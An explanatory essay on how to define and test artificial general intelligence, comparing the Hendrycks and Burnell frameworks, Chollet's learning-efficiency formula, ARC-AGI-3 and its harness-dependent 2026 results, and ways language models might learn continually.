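In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues (including Morris and Legg) published a framework that does require a human sample. It also has ten parts, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Learning is a separate faculty, with several kinds listed under it.

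Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the developers can't have trained the system on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. They then give the same tasks to a large group of people, with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, they work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty, which Burnell and colleagues don't combine into a single score.

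The people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. Burnell and colleagues wanted a broad sample, but also people with the knowledge that real-world tasks require, which adults usually get through formal schooling.

They didn't set a pass mark for AGI, but they did interpret some possible score profiles. A system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". One above the median on all ten probably does well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample at anything the tests cover. They would want to examine even that result further before drawing conclusions from it.

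Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, the chance would be one half multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true share is higher, but it can't be more than half. At least half of the human sample, and probably far more, would therefore have what Burnell and colleagues call significant weaknesses. At most 1% of people could reach the 99th percentile on all ten, and nobody would if the faculties were independent, because the chance would be one in a hundred billion billion.

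The 2026 paper has no results for real systems, only made-up profiles to show what such results might look like. Good tests don't yet exist for much of the framework. Burnell and colleagues announced the framework alongside a public competition to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five areas with the largest gaps in testing.

| | Tasks | Human baseline | Pass mark for AGI | Physical work |
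|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Outperform them at "most" of it | Not mentioned |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning | Adults who have the skill | Several levels; Competent is the 50th percentile | Not required |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten broad mental abilities | A well-educated adult | 100 points out of 100 | Excluded |
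| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | Adults with upper secondary education | None set | Motor control included; touch and smell not covered in detail |

### Adding up a jagged profile

Researchers call GPT-5's profile jagged because it is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Todd observes that recent models can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and know more languages than any person, yet are worse than almost all humans at managing something that takes more than a couple of days, such as organizing a contractor to decorate a bathroom. The Hendrycks score shows only the low points, because no ability can earn more than 10. GPT-5 gets 10 for mathematics and would get the same score if it were the best mathematician in the world.

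To get from ten scores to one verdict, somebody has to choose a rule for combining them. Different rules treat the same two models very differently:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all ten scores (out of 100) | 27 | 57 |
| Weakest score (out of 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Number of abilities with at least 5 points | 2 | 5 |
| Number of abilities with full marks | 0 | 2 |

GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI if its scores are added together. If only the lowest score counts, it is at zero, the same as GPT-4, even though its total is 30 points higher and it has one score of zero where GPT-4 had four.

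The choice of rule matters much more than the choice of weights. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are one reasonable option among others. But doubling the weight of long-term memory storage lowers GPT-5's score only from 57% to about 52%, and doubling the weight of mathematics raises it only to about 61%.

"Anything a human can do" covers every task in T, so a system that fails even one doesn't meet the definition. If s(t) is 1 when the system can do or learn task t and 0 when it can't, the minimum of s(t) over all tasks must be 1. An average would let skill at calculus make up for being unable to remember yesterday, which the word "anything" rules out.

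Hendrycks and colleagues have some sympathy with this. They compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. They also warn that the total "could be misleading", because a system might score 90 with full marks on nine abilities and zero for long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

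The two rules agree at the chosen pass mark of 100. A system can score 100 only by getting 10 on every ability, so its weakest score is also 10. The rules differ on how far a system is from AGI, and on which systems would qualify if somebody lowered the pass mark. A pass mark of 90 on the sum would count the amnesiac system as AGI, while a pass mark of 9 on the weakest score would not.

One good reason not to rely on the weakest score alone, though, is that some people would fail. Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, would have scored close to zero on both visual and auditory processing, and nobody thinks she lacked general intelligence. A test that used only her weakest score would be measuring something other than general intelligence, or at least something in addition to it.

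The weakest score also depends heavily on how finely the testers divide the abilities. The Hendrycks framework splits its ten abilities into 47 narrower ones, each with its own score. GPT-5 scores zero on 18 of these, including one in on-the-spot reasoning, even though its overall score for that ability is 7 out of 10. Burnell and colleagues instead treat storing and retrieving information as a single faculty, memory. If we merge those two abilities in the Hendrycks framework, GPT-5 scores 4 out of 20 for memory, and its weakest score rises from zero to the equivalent of 2 out of 10.

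Finally, the weakest score comes from a single measurement, so one badly designed test can determine the result. Burnell and colleagues mention that a system can get very different results when it repeats the same task. If ten scores each contain some error, the lowest is likely to be one that came out too low by chance.

Other published rules fall between these extremes or don't use a total. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rise in a system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, or in its expected performance over some other very broad set of tasks. This is still an average, so strength in some tasks can make up for failure in others.

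*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes a system's worst result in each family. The system reaches a level only if it clears a separate threshold in every family. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds of this kind. Its "Baby AGI" level, one below full AGI, requires a score of at least 0.5 for coordination and a minimum rate of self-improvement in several domains, among other conditions. These numbers are defaults that people in a particular field can make stricter.

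Thresholds seem the best of these options for the do-or-learn definition. A high score in one area can't make up for a complete failure in another, and the threshold can be set below full marks. GPT-5 fails only on long-term memory storage if the threshold is 3 points on each ability, and on five abilities if it is 5 points. Either result is more informative than "57" or "0", because a developer can see from it what to fix. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and Keller would fail any threshold above zero for sight. Testers would need to allow some exceptions, as they already do when they excuse a system for having no legs.

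### Physical work

Morris and colleagues don't require physical tasks, partly because robots lag behind other kinds of AI. But they accept that physical skill makes a system more general, and that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world to succeed at some cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities on principle, because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors".

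This argument works for hardware. If a program can't lift a box because it has no arms, we learn nothing about its intelligence, just as we would learn nothing about a person's. But a lot of physical skill is control, which is mostly a matter for the brain. Someone learning to ride a bicycle already has the legs for it, and spends a few afternoons learning control. So the argument is a reason to excuse a system for having no hands, but not for being unable to learn to use a good pair of robot hands attached to it.

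Burnell and colleagues come closer to this distinction. They list motor control, the ability to control a body or robotic parts, as a form of generation. They say touch and smell would be useful for cooking or manufacturing, but don't cover these senses in detail because it is unclear how important they are for intelligent behaviour.

As worded, the do-or-learn definition includes physical work, so it would need a similar test. Testers could give the system a capable robot body and see whether it learns to make coffee or change a diaper. Leaving out physical work is simpler, and may be sensible for someone who mainly cares about office work or scientific research. But that changes the definition to "any cognitive task", which a system could meet years before it met the original.

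### Testing abilities or testing jobs

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at work, while the Hendrycks and Burnell frameworks test the mental abilities that work is supposed to depend on. An ability test is much quicker to run than a trial in a job, and it applies to many jobs at once. It can also help explain why a system fails at a job. If a system makes a poor project manager, for example, a low score for planning or social cognition suggests a reason. Unlike a list of jobs, a list of mental abilities doesn't go out of date as the labour market changes.

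Revenue is a particularly poor measure of ability. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also make billions.

Ability tests can also reveal what Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is a model with no lasting memory that gets by because its users put everything it needs, such as all the code for a project, into a very large context window. It may do well on a short assignment, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect this method to fail on work that takes days or weeks.

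However, the do-or-learn definition lets a system use any method to do a task. People also work around their weaknesses. A forgetful lawyer who writes everything down can still practise law, even if she would do badly on a memory test. A system can do a task if its workaround holds up for the whole task, and a longer trial would also reveal a workaround that lasts only a day.

The bigger problem is that ability tests were designed for people. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll map shows which abilities tend to occur together in humans. A person who can solve calculus problems can nearly always remember what she did yesterday, so a calculus exam is also a sign of many other abilities. GPT-5 scores 10 for mathematics and zero for memory storage, so the same inference fails for it. Morris and colleagues warned that tests from human psychology need checking before anyone uses them on machines. Burnell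 and colleagues admit that researchers still have to show how a weakness in one faculty affects a system's performance on real tasks.

Lists of abilities may also omit some that nobody has thought of. Todd guessed that even full marks on the Hendrycks framework wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to benchmark. A trial in an actual job avoids this problem. If bookkeeping requires an ability that isn't on any psychologist's list, a system without it will do the bookkeeping badly.

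Both kinds of test depend on which tools the testers allow. Burnell and colleagues point out that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches. They want the human sample to have the same tools as the system. Morris and colleagues would let the choice depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is what the car would replace. The definition therefore also needs to specify which tools the human has, because an accountant with a spreadsheet is a much stronger competitor than one with a pencil.

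Burnell and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, and consider it essential to test a system on the real work before deploying it. Testing against the do-or-learn definition also requires both. No one can run a trial for every job, so testers need ability scores to estimate how a system would do at the jobs they haven't tried, and trials on some real jobs to check those estimates.

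## Measuring how efficiently a system learns

Ability tests and job trials mostly measure what a system can already do, and a high score on a familiar task is poor evidence that the system can learn other tasks unaided.

In people, skill at a task is fairly good evidence of a general ability to learn. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, and whatever enabled her to learn chess would probably help her learn other things too. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that this inference fails for machines, because developers can make them more skilled at a task without making them any better at learning.

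A system can solve a problem without learning if an engineer builds in the knowledge. For example, an engineer can work out the answer to a puzzle from an IQ test and write a program that produces it. The engineer did all the thinking, and the program will be useless on the next puzzle.

Developers can also supply unlimited practice. Chollet imagined a program that stores a suitable response to every situation it has met and, in a new situation, looks up the most similar one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well while barely generalizing. A real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for players who weren't champions to find ways to beat it reliably. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than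 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with an unfamiliar character on the first attempt.

### Chollet's definition

Chollet proposed defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent. Chollet didn't claim this was the only valid definition, but he thought researchers could use it to design better tests.

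His formula for a system's intelligence, slightly rewritten, is:

**I = average over tasks t of [ ω(t) × θ(t) × Σ p(C) × GD(t, C) / (P(t) + E(t, C)) ]**

The terms have the following meanings:

- The scope is the set of tasks in the average. ω(t) is the value the tester places on task t, which is zero for tasks that don't matter to people.
- θ(t) is the level of skill that counts as solving the task. The tester chooses this as well.
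- C is a curriculum, meaning the series of situations and feedback that the system goes through as it learns, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to θ(t), so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score.
- P(t) stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains when it starts.
- E(t, C) stands for experience, the relevant information that the system receives while learning and that is new to it.
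- GD(t, C) stands for generalization difficulty, the share of the solution that someone would still lack if they had the starting system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

The "solution" is the shortest program that reaches the required skill. Chollet measured its length by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did for their environments, and expressed priors and experience as fractions or multiples of that length.

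Experience includes only the practice a learner still learns from. If a fast learner sits through a 100-lesson course but picks up everything in the first 10 lessons, only those 10 count, whereas all 100 count for a slow learner who needs them.

Generalization difficulty is the least intuitive term. Chollet illustrated it with points on a line. A system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true", and the simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". It then gets a new point at −0.1, which is actually "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that remembers both earlier points and copies the label of the nearer one would get this right. The task therefore has some generalization difficulty, because the simplest rule that worked in the past doesn't work in the future. When it does work, GD is zero and the task adds nothing to the system's score. (Chollet's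 text calls GD the share of the solution that training "explains", but his equation gives the share it leaves unexplained.)

### An example with numbers

Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain card game well is 1,000 bits long, and each game supplies 10 bits of relevant information. Systems X and Y both start with 200 of the 1,000 bits. X plays well after 80 games and Y after 380. Y's games supply 3,800 bits, more than the length of the whole program, because Y has to receive much of the information several times. System Z needs only 5 games because its developers built in 950 bits.

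To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose ω and θ both equal 1, each system has only one possible curriculum, and GD is 0.5 for both X and Y.

| System | Priors | Games played | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.2 | 80 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0.2 | 380 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Z | 0.95 | 5 | 0.05 | At most 0.05 | At most 0.05 |

All three systems end up equally good at the game, so an examiner who only watched them play couldn't tell them apart. X scores four times as high as Y because it needed much less information to reach that level.

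Z learned fastest but has the lowest score because its developers gave it 950 of the 1,000 bits at the start. At most 50 were missing, which limits its generalization difficulty to 0.05. The denominator doesn't explain the low score, since Z's priors and experience add up to 1.0, the same as X's.

The do-or-learn condition gives a different result. With a learning budget of 100 games, X and Z pass and Y fails, and Z's head start makes no difference. A system with every human skill built in would count as an AGI under this condition because it could already do everything a human can, but it would score close to zero on Chollet's formula because it would have nothing left to learn.

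The definition and the formula can give different results like this because the definition considers only which skills a system ends up with, while the formula measures how it gets them. But the formula matters to anyone applying the definition, because success at the card game is a much better reason to expect success at the next game from X than from Z.

### What nobody can compute

Priors, experience and generalization difficulty all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate their exact values for a real system, as with Legg and Hutter's measure. Good approximations are also out of reach for most human skills, such as comforting a frightened child, because nobody knows how to write any program that performs them, let alone the shortest one. Chollet acknowledged that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical.

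The other terms are easier to determine. Testers can estimate the probability of a curriculum by training the system many times, and they choose the scope, values and skill thresholds themselves.

It's also unclear whether a language model's pretraining counts as prior knowledge or as experience, as it was for the 17 years before a teenager's first driving lesson. The distinction matters less in Chollet's formula than in most comparisons, because he measures priors and experience in the same units and adds them together. If a model learned most of a solution during pretraining, the formula's denominator is large either way.

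Chollet advised comparing systems on the same tasks, at the same level of skill and with similar priors, so that testers only need to measure experience. For comparisons with people, he recommended tasks that require only knowledge that humans have innately. He took his list of innate knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that covers the persistence of objects, the goals of agents, small numbers and basic geometry.

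### The first two ARC tests

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose original version is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 private so developers couldn't prepare for them.

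The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, recounts in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that progress was slow at first. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, began to make progress. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, with the same format but harder puzzles, which take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30.

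The foundation thinks that developers have since trained models to be good at these puzzles too, intentionally or not. A model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check its solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, millions of times over. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle only as numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt hadn't mentioned them or the test. This strongly suggests that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much its score depended on them.

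### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The foundation defines an AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This is the learning clause, with the system allowed only as much learning as a human would need. In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 to measure how far AI systems are from that standard.

The test consists of 135 small video games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object she controls or how to win. Nothing moves until she acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic mechanics, and the later levels combine what the player has learned.

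The designers left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that winning takes more than luck, they had a program press keys at random for up to a million steps, and required that it not beat any level after the first. They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. This comparison is a rough, practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring how much one solution reveals about another.

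Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the last 55 for a competition. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that entries run on a single graphics processor for up to nine hours without network access. Models available only over the internet therefore can't take part.

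For the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people in ten finished each one. A typical person wouldn't finish them all. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48%, apparently on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

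### The scoring rule

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, including those spent exploring. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the upper median, for example the third-best of four or five. If that person took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for the level is:

**S = min(1.15, h / a)²**

An AI that takes as many actions as the human baseline scores 100%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An AI that beats the baseline can score above 100%, up to a limit. That limit is about 132% in the equation (1.15 squared is 1.3225) but 115% in the paper's text.

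The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number. This score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI completed. The total score is the average over all games.

In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. An AI that completes the first three levels, whose weights add up to 6, with the same number of actions as the baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Another AI that completes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each scores 25%. The second AI scored lower even though it solved the whole game, so a total score of 40% doesn't mean that a system solved 40% of the games.

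ARC-AGI-3 has a rough substitute for some of the terms in Chollet's formula, but not for all of them:

| Chollet's term | In ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Scope | Small grid games that need only Core Knowledge |
| Value of each task | Equal for all games; later levels count more |
| Skill threshold | Completing the level |
| Experience | Number of actions |
| Priors | Not measured; designers try to make other knowledge useless |
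| Generalization difficulty | Not measured; designers try to make every game new |

Counting actions is a sensible way to measure practice, since each action gives the player a chance to learn something about the game. But the count doesn't include time spent thinking. An AI can reason for any length of time between moves, whereas the foundation stopped its human testers after 30 minutes at most.

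### Scores from March to September 2026

At release, every leading model scored below 1%. The April revision of the foundation's paper lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview second, at 0.40%. In July, the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16% for that model, also on the semi-private set. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% on the same set with what ARC Prize calls the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

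OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* used the higher figure, 99.9%, to claim that the model "saturates" the test. Many news reports compared that figure with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web made the same comparison in its launch coverage, but its later article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two models released in the same year.

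### What the two harnesses do

OpenAI had already explained the main difference in July, after looking into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 even though it had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. The official harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 complete grids would fit. The later levels of some games take people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the beginning of a level before the model reached the end.

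OpenAI then tried keeping the reasoning and summarizing the conversation when it got too long, instead of cutting it off. It uses these settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Provider Adapter harness applies the same two changes to Astra. The effect was even larger, as ARC Prize's scores for different amounts of reasoning show:

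| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped a lot, though Astra did better with none than with a little. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, the adapter should have little reasoning to keep, so much of the benefit may come from its better handling of the game's history. ARC Prize didn't publish results for the two changes separately.

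According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models using the same minimal interface, with each model deciding for itself what to write down. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. The 62.7% figure is therefore the right one for ranking Astra against Claude Opus 5.

The 99.9% figure seems more relevant to the learning clause. The human testers remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that forgets its own after every move is at a disadvantage. The changes are also general-purpose settings that contain no advice about the games. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that it gave the model hints, although Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that independent researchers attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimization.

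The foundation has good reason to be wary of harnesses in general. In its early tests, researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Much of the improvement evidently depended on strategies that suited particular games. The foundation also predicted that companies would eventually build the most general ideas from harnesses into the models they sell, which is roughly what happened with Astra's memory features.

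ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This is a stricter requirement than it set for people, and perhaps stricter than it sounds. If OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average human tester is about right, Astra's score of 62.7% on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones, was already above average.

### Faster than people, by one measure

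With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that could solve the games would need much more exploration than a person. Instead, it found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have learned how a game works.

Astra doesn't look efficient if the learning budget is in dollars. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. AI prices tend to fall, so this comparison may not hold for long. Whether Astra looks efficient again depends on which resource the tester counts.

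### One class of puzzle

The most serious objection to ARC-AGI-3 is that it may only measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Every game is turn-based, is played on a grid, and has fixed rules and a definite way to win. Someone could excel at such games but be slow to learn Finnish or plumbing. In 2019, Chollet acknowledged a similar weakness in his first test, which was that nobody had shown that its scores predict performance at anything else. He also conceded that his hopes for the test might prove as mistaken as the earlier hope that a chess program would reveal how people think.

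A developer can also train a model on a whole class of puzzle. The semi-private games are secret, so a developer can't easily train a model on them, but it could use thousands of invented games in the same style. The foundation says this would raise scores without making a model any better at other things. ARC Prize didn't report whether OpenAI had done this with Astra, and we can't tell from a score alone.

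There is some evidence that these models can learn other games. OpenAI mentions a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the game is a sequel and the training data may well have included a lot about the original.

Prior knowledge is also a problem for the test. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use a test of this kind on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. A language model that has read many descriptions of video games surely has more. Taken literally, this rule would exclude every model on the leaderboard. The adults in San Francisco had acquired plenty of knowledge too, and many had presumably played video games. The designers tried to make such knowledge useless to both people and models, but they cannot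 measure how well they succeeded.

It's also uncertain which ability the games test. The subtitle of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* attributes results on ARC-AGI-3 to perception, not planning. This is plausible, because people see a picture while the models usually get thousands of cells as text. The foundation disagrees, citing Claude Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% with the Duke harness and the same input. But that harness let the model write code to extract information from earlier grids, which could have made up for poor perception. If the early models failed mostly because they had trouble reading the grid, their scores below 1% are weak evidence of how well they learn.

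ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a perfect score wouldn't be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when it published Astra's results. It says the test's scope is tightly bounded and the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Its own definition also implies that a perfect score isn't proof, since "any skill a human can" acquire includes far more than grid games.

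A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can learn one kind of unfamiliar task within a human learning budget, and weaker evidence about everything else in T. A low score could count for more, because a system that can't learn these games at all fails the definition, but a tester would first have to rule out the harness and the input format as causes. The foundation also chooses its tasks to target models' weaknesses. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the 2025 competition, describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A new version will therefore tend to make the gap between people and machines look wider than it is across human tasks in general.

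One remedy would be to measure learning in the same way for many other skills, such as driving, bookkeeping or a foreign language, but collecting the human baseline would take much longer per skill. The foundation's testers spent 428 hours on 414 short games. If learning to drive takes 20 hours of practice, ten learners would need 200 hours for that one skill, and ten people learning Finnish would need several years.

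## Whether the learning must last and go unaided

Someone can finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in a few minutes and forget it by the next morning without affecting her score. But a student of Finnish who learned a hundred words every Monday and forgot them every Tuesday would never be able to read a newspaper. Most skills in T are worth learning only if they last, and a test made of short games provides little evidence about whether a system retains what it learns.

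The games also don't settle how much help a learner may have. The testers pick the game, and the screen shows the player when she has won. A person learning a trade often has to work out for herself what she doesn't know, how to practise it and whether she is improving.

Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as separate faculties. In their terms, a system fails at learning if it can recall old facts but can't take in a new one, and fails at memory if it takes in the new fact but later loses it. A system could therefore pass a test of learning and later forget everything it learned. The do-or-learn definition plausibly requires both faculties, since we wouldn't say somebody had learned to drive if they had lost the skill by evening. Burnell and colleagues add that many current systems learn only during training or within the context window, and that robust behaviour would require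 them to keep what they learn.

Continual learning means acquiring knowledge or skill during use and keeping it afterwards. A system built on a language model can put what it learns in three places: the context window, stored notes and the weights.

### Learning within the context window

Suppose a firm uses a language model as a bookkeeper and has its own rules for recording travel expenses. The simplest way to teach the model is to put the rules, or a few worked examples, into its context window. It can follow them at once, and its weights don't change.

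Some real learning may happen in the context window, though it can look like a trick. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, recalled a relevant experiment in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a line, and the network learned to predict the next one. Its inner workings partly resembled gradient descent, the procedure developers use to adjust weights during training. Karpathy stressed that nobody really knows how learning in the context window works.

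A model can directly use what is in its context window. Karpathy compared the window to working memory, and the knowledge in the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. A model that has to describe a book from its weights gets it roughly right, and does much better with the chapter in the window.

Patel quantified the difference using the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the weights have 0.07 bits of storage for each token. In the context window, each token takes up about 320 kilobytes, or 35 million times as much.

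That is also why a long window takes so much memory. At 320 kilobytes each, a million tokens need 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. If the bookkeeping job involved reading 30,000 tokens a day, a million-token window would be full after 33 working days. Six months of work would need about 3.75 million tokens and 1,200 gigabytes. Other models may need less memory per token, but the total still grows with everything the model reads.

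When the session ends, the context window empties and the model loses what it learned. Patel gave an example in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (June 2025). He was writing an essay with a model, and the first few paragraphs it wrote were bad. After he rewrote them and showed it his versions, its suggestions improved, but by the next session it had lost everything it had picked up about his style.

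Learning in the context window can also fail during a session. Users report that models get worse at taking everything into account when the window is very full. Habits from training can interfere too. For a small, unusual program that trains chatbots, Karpathy wrote his own routine for coordinating eight processors. The coding models he tried kept suggesting the standard routine, which he had deliberately left out.

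People can learn from very sparse feedback, but at least one 2025 model did badly with it. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule and finds out only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues required fewer than 15 errors to earn a single point, and GPT-5 didn't earn it. This was a failure to learn within one sitting, regardless of whether the learning would have lasted.

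### Stored notes

The harness can save text outside the model and put it back into the context window later. It may summarize a long session and continue from the summary, or keep a collection of documents and search them when a relevant topic comes up. Developers call the search method retrieval-augmented generation.

Notes last as long as somebody keeps the file, and they take up very little space. The bookkeeper's six months of reading would come to roughly 15 megabytes as plain text, compared with 1,200 gigabytes in the context window. The model only has to load the few pages it needs.

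But the notes have to include the right information. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can compress a session into a summary. Patel found that after it did so, it would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. A human colleague might forget the reason too, but she would probably remember that there had been one.

The system also has to check its notes at the right moment. Burnell and colleagues' list of memory abilities includes prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when a cue arises, such as buying milk when you reach the shop. A note that a certain supplier tends to bill twice in March helps only if something prompts the harness to find it in March. Wrong or outdated notes also cause trouble, and Burnell and colleagues include forgetting, meaning clearing out such information, in their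 list.

Some skills are hard to write down. Patel asked his readers to imagine a saxophone teacher who lets a student make one attempt, sends her away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next student, who then tries to play Charlie Parker. No student would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became.

The comparison is convincing for the saxophone, where most of the skill is in the lips and fingers, but less so for bookkeeping. An experienced bookkeeper could write down much of what she knows about her firm, and her replacement would already be a trained bookkeeper. Patel himself made an exception for software engineering, because so much of it is text.

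### Changing the weights

Developers can train a model further to change what it does without using the context window. In fine-tuning, they train it on examples of the new task. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training procedure makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones.

A change to the weights stays until later training alters it, and nobody has to put the skill into words. That makes it the closest of these methods to how a person learns an instrument. But it also takes more work and money. Somebody has to collect examples or build a practice environment, pay for the computation and check the result. If every customer wants a model fitted to her own preferences, the developer also has to store a separate version for each.

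An option that needs less computation is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original ones alone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that such a module, continually adjusted by experience, could serve as long-term memory. Karpathy had a similar idea, with perhaps one adapter per person. He thinks something comparable happens when people sleep and the brain turns the day's events into lasting changes. He said language models have no equivalent phase in which they review what happened and work it into their weights.

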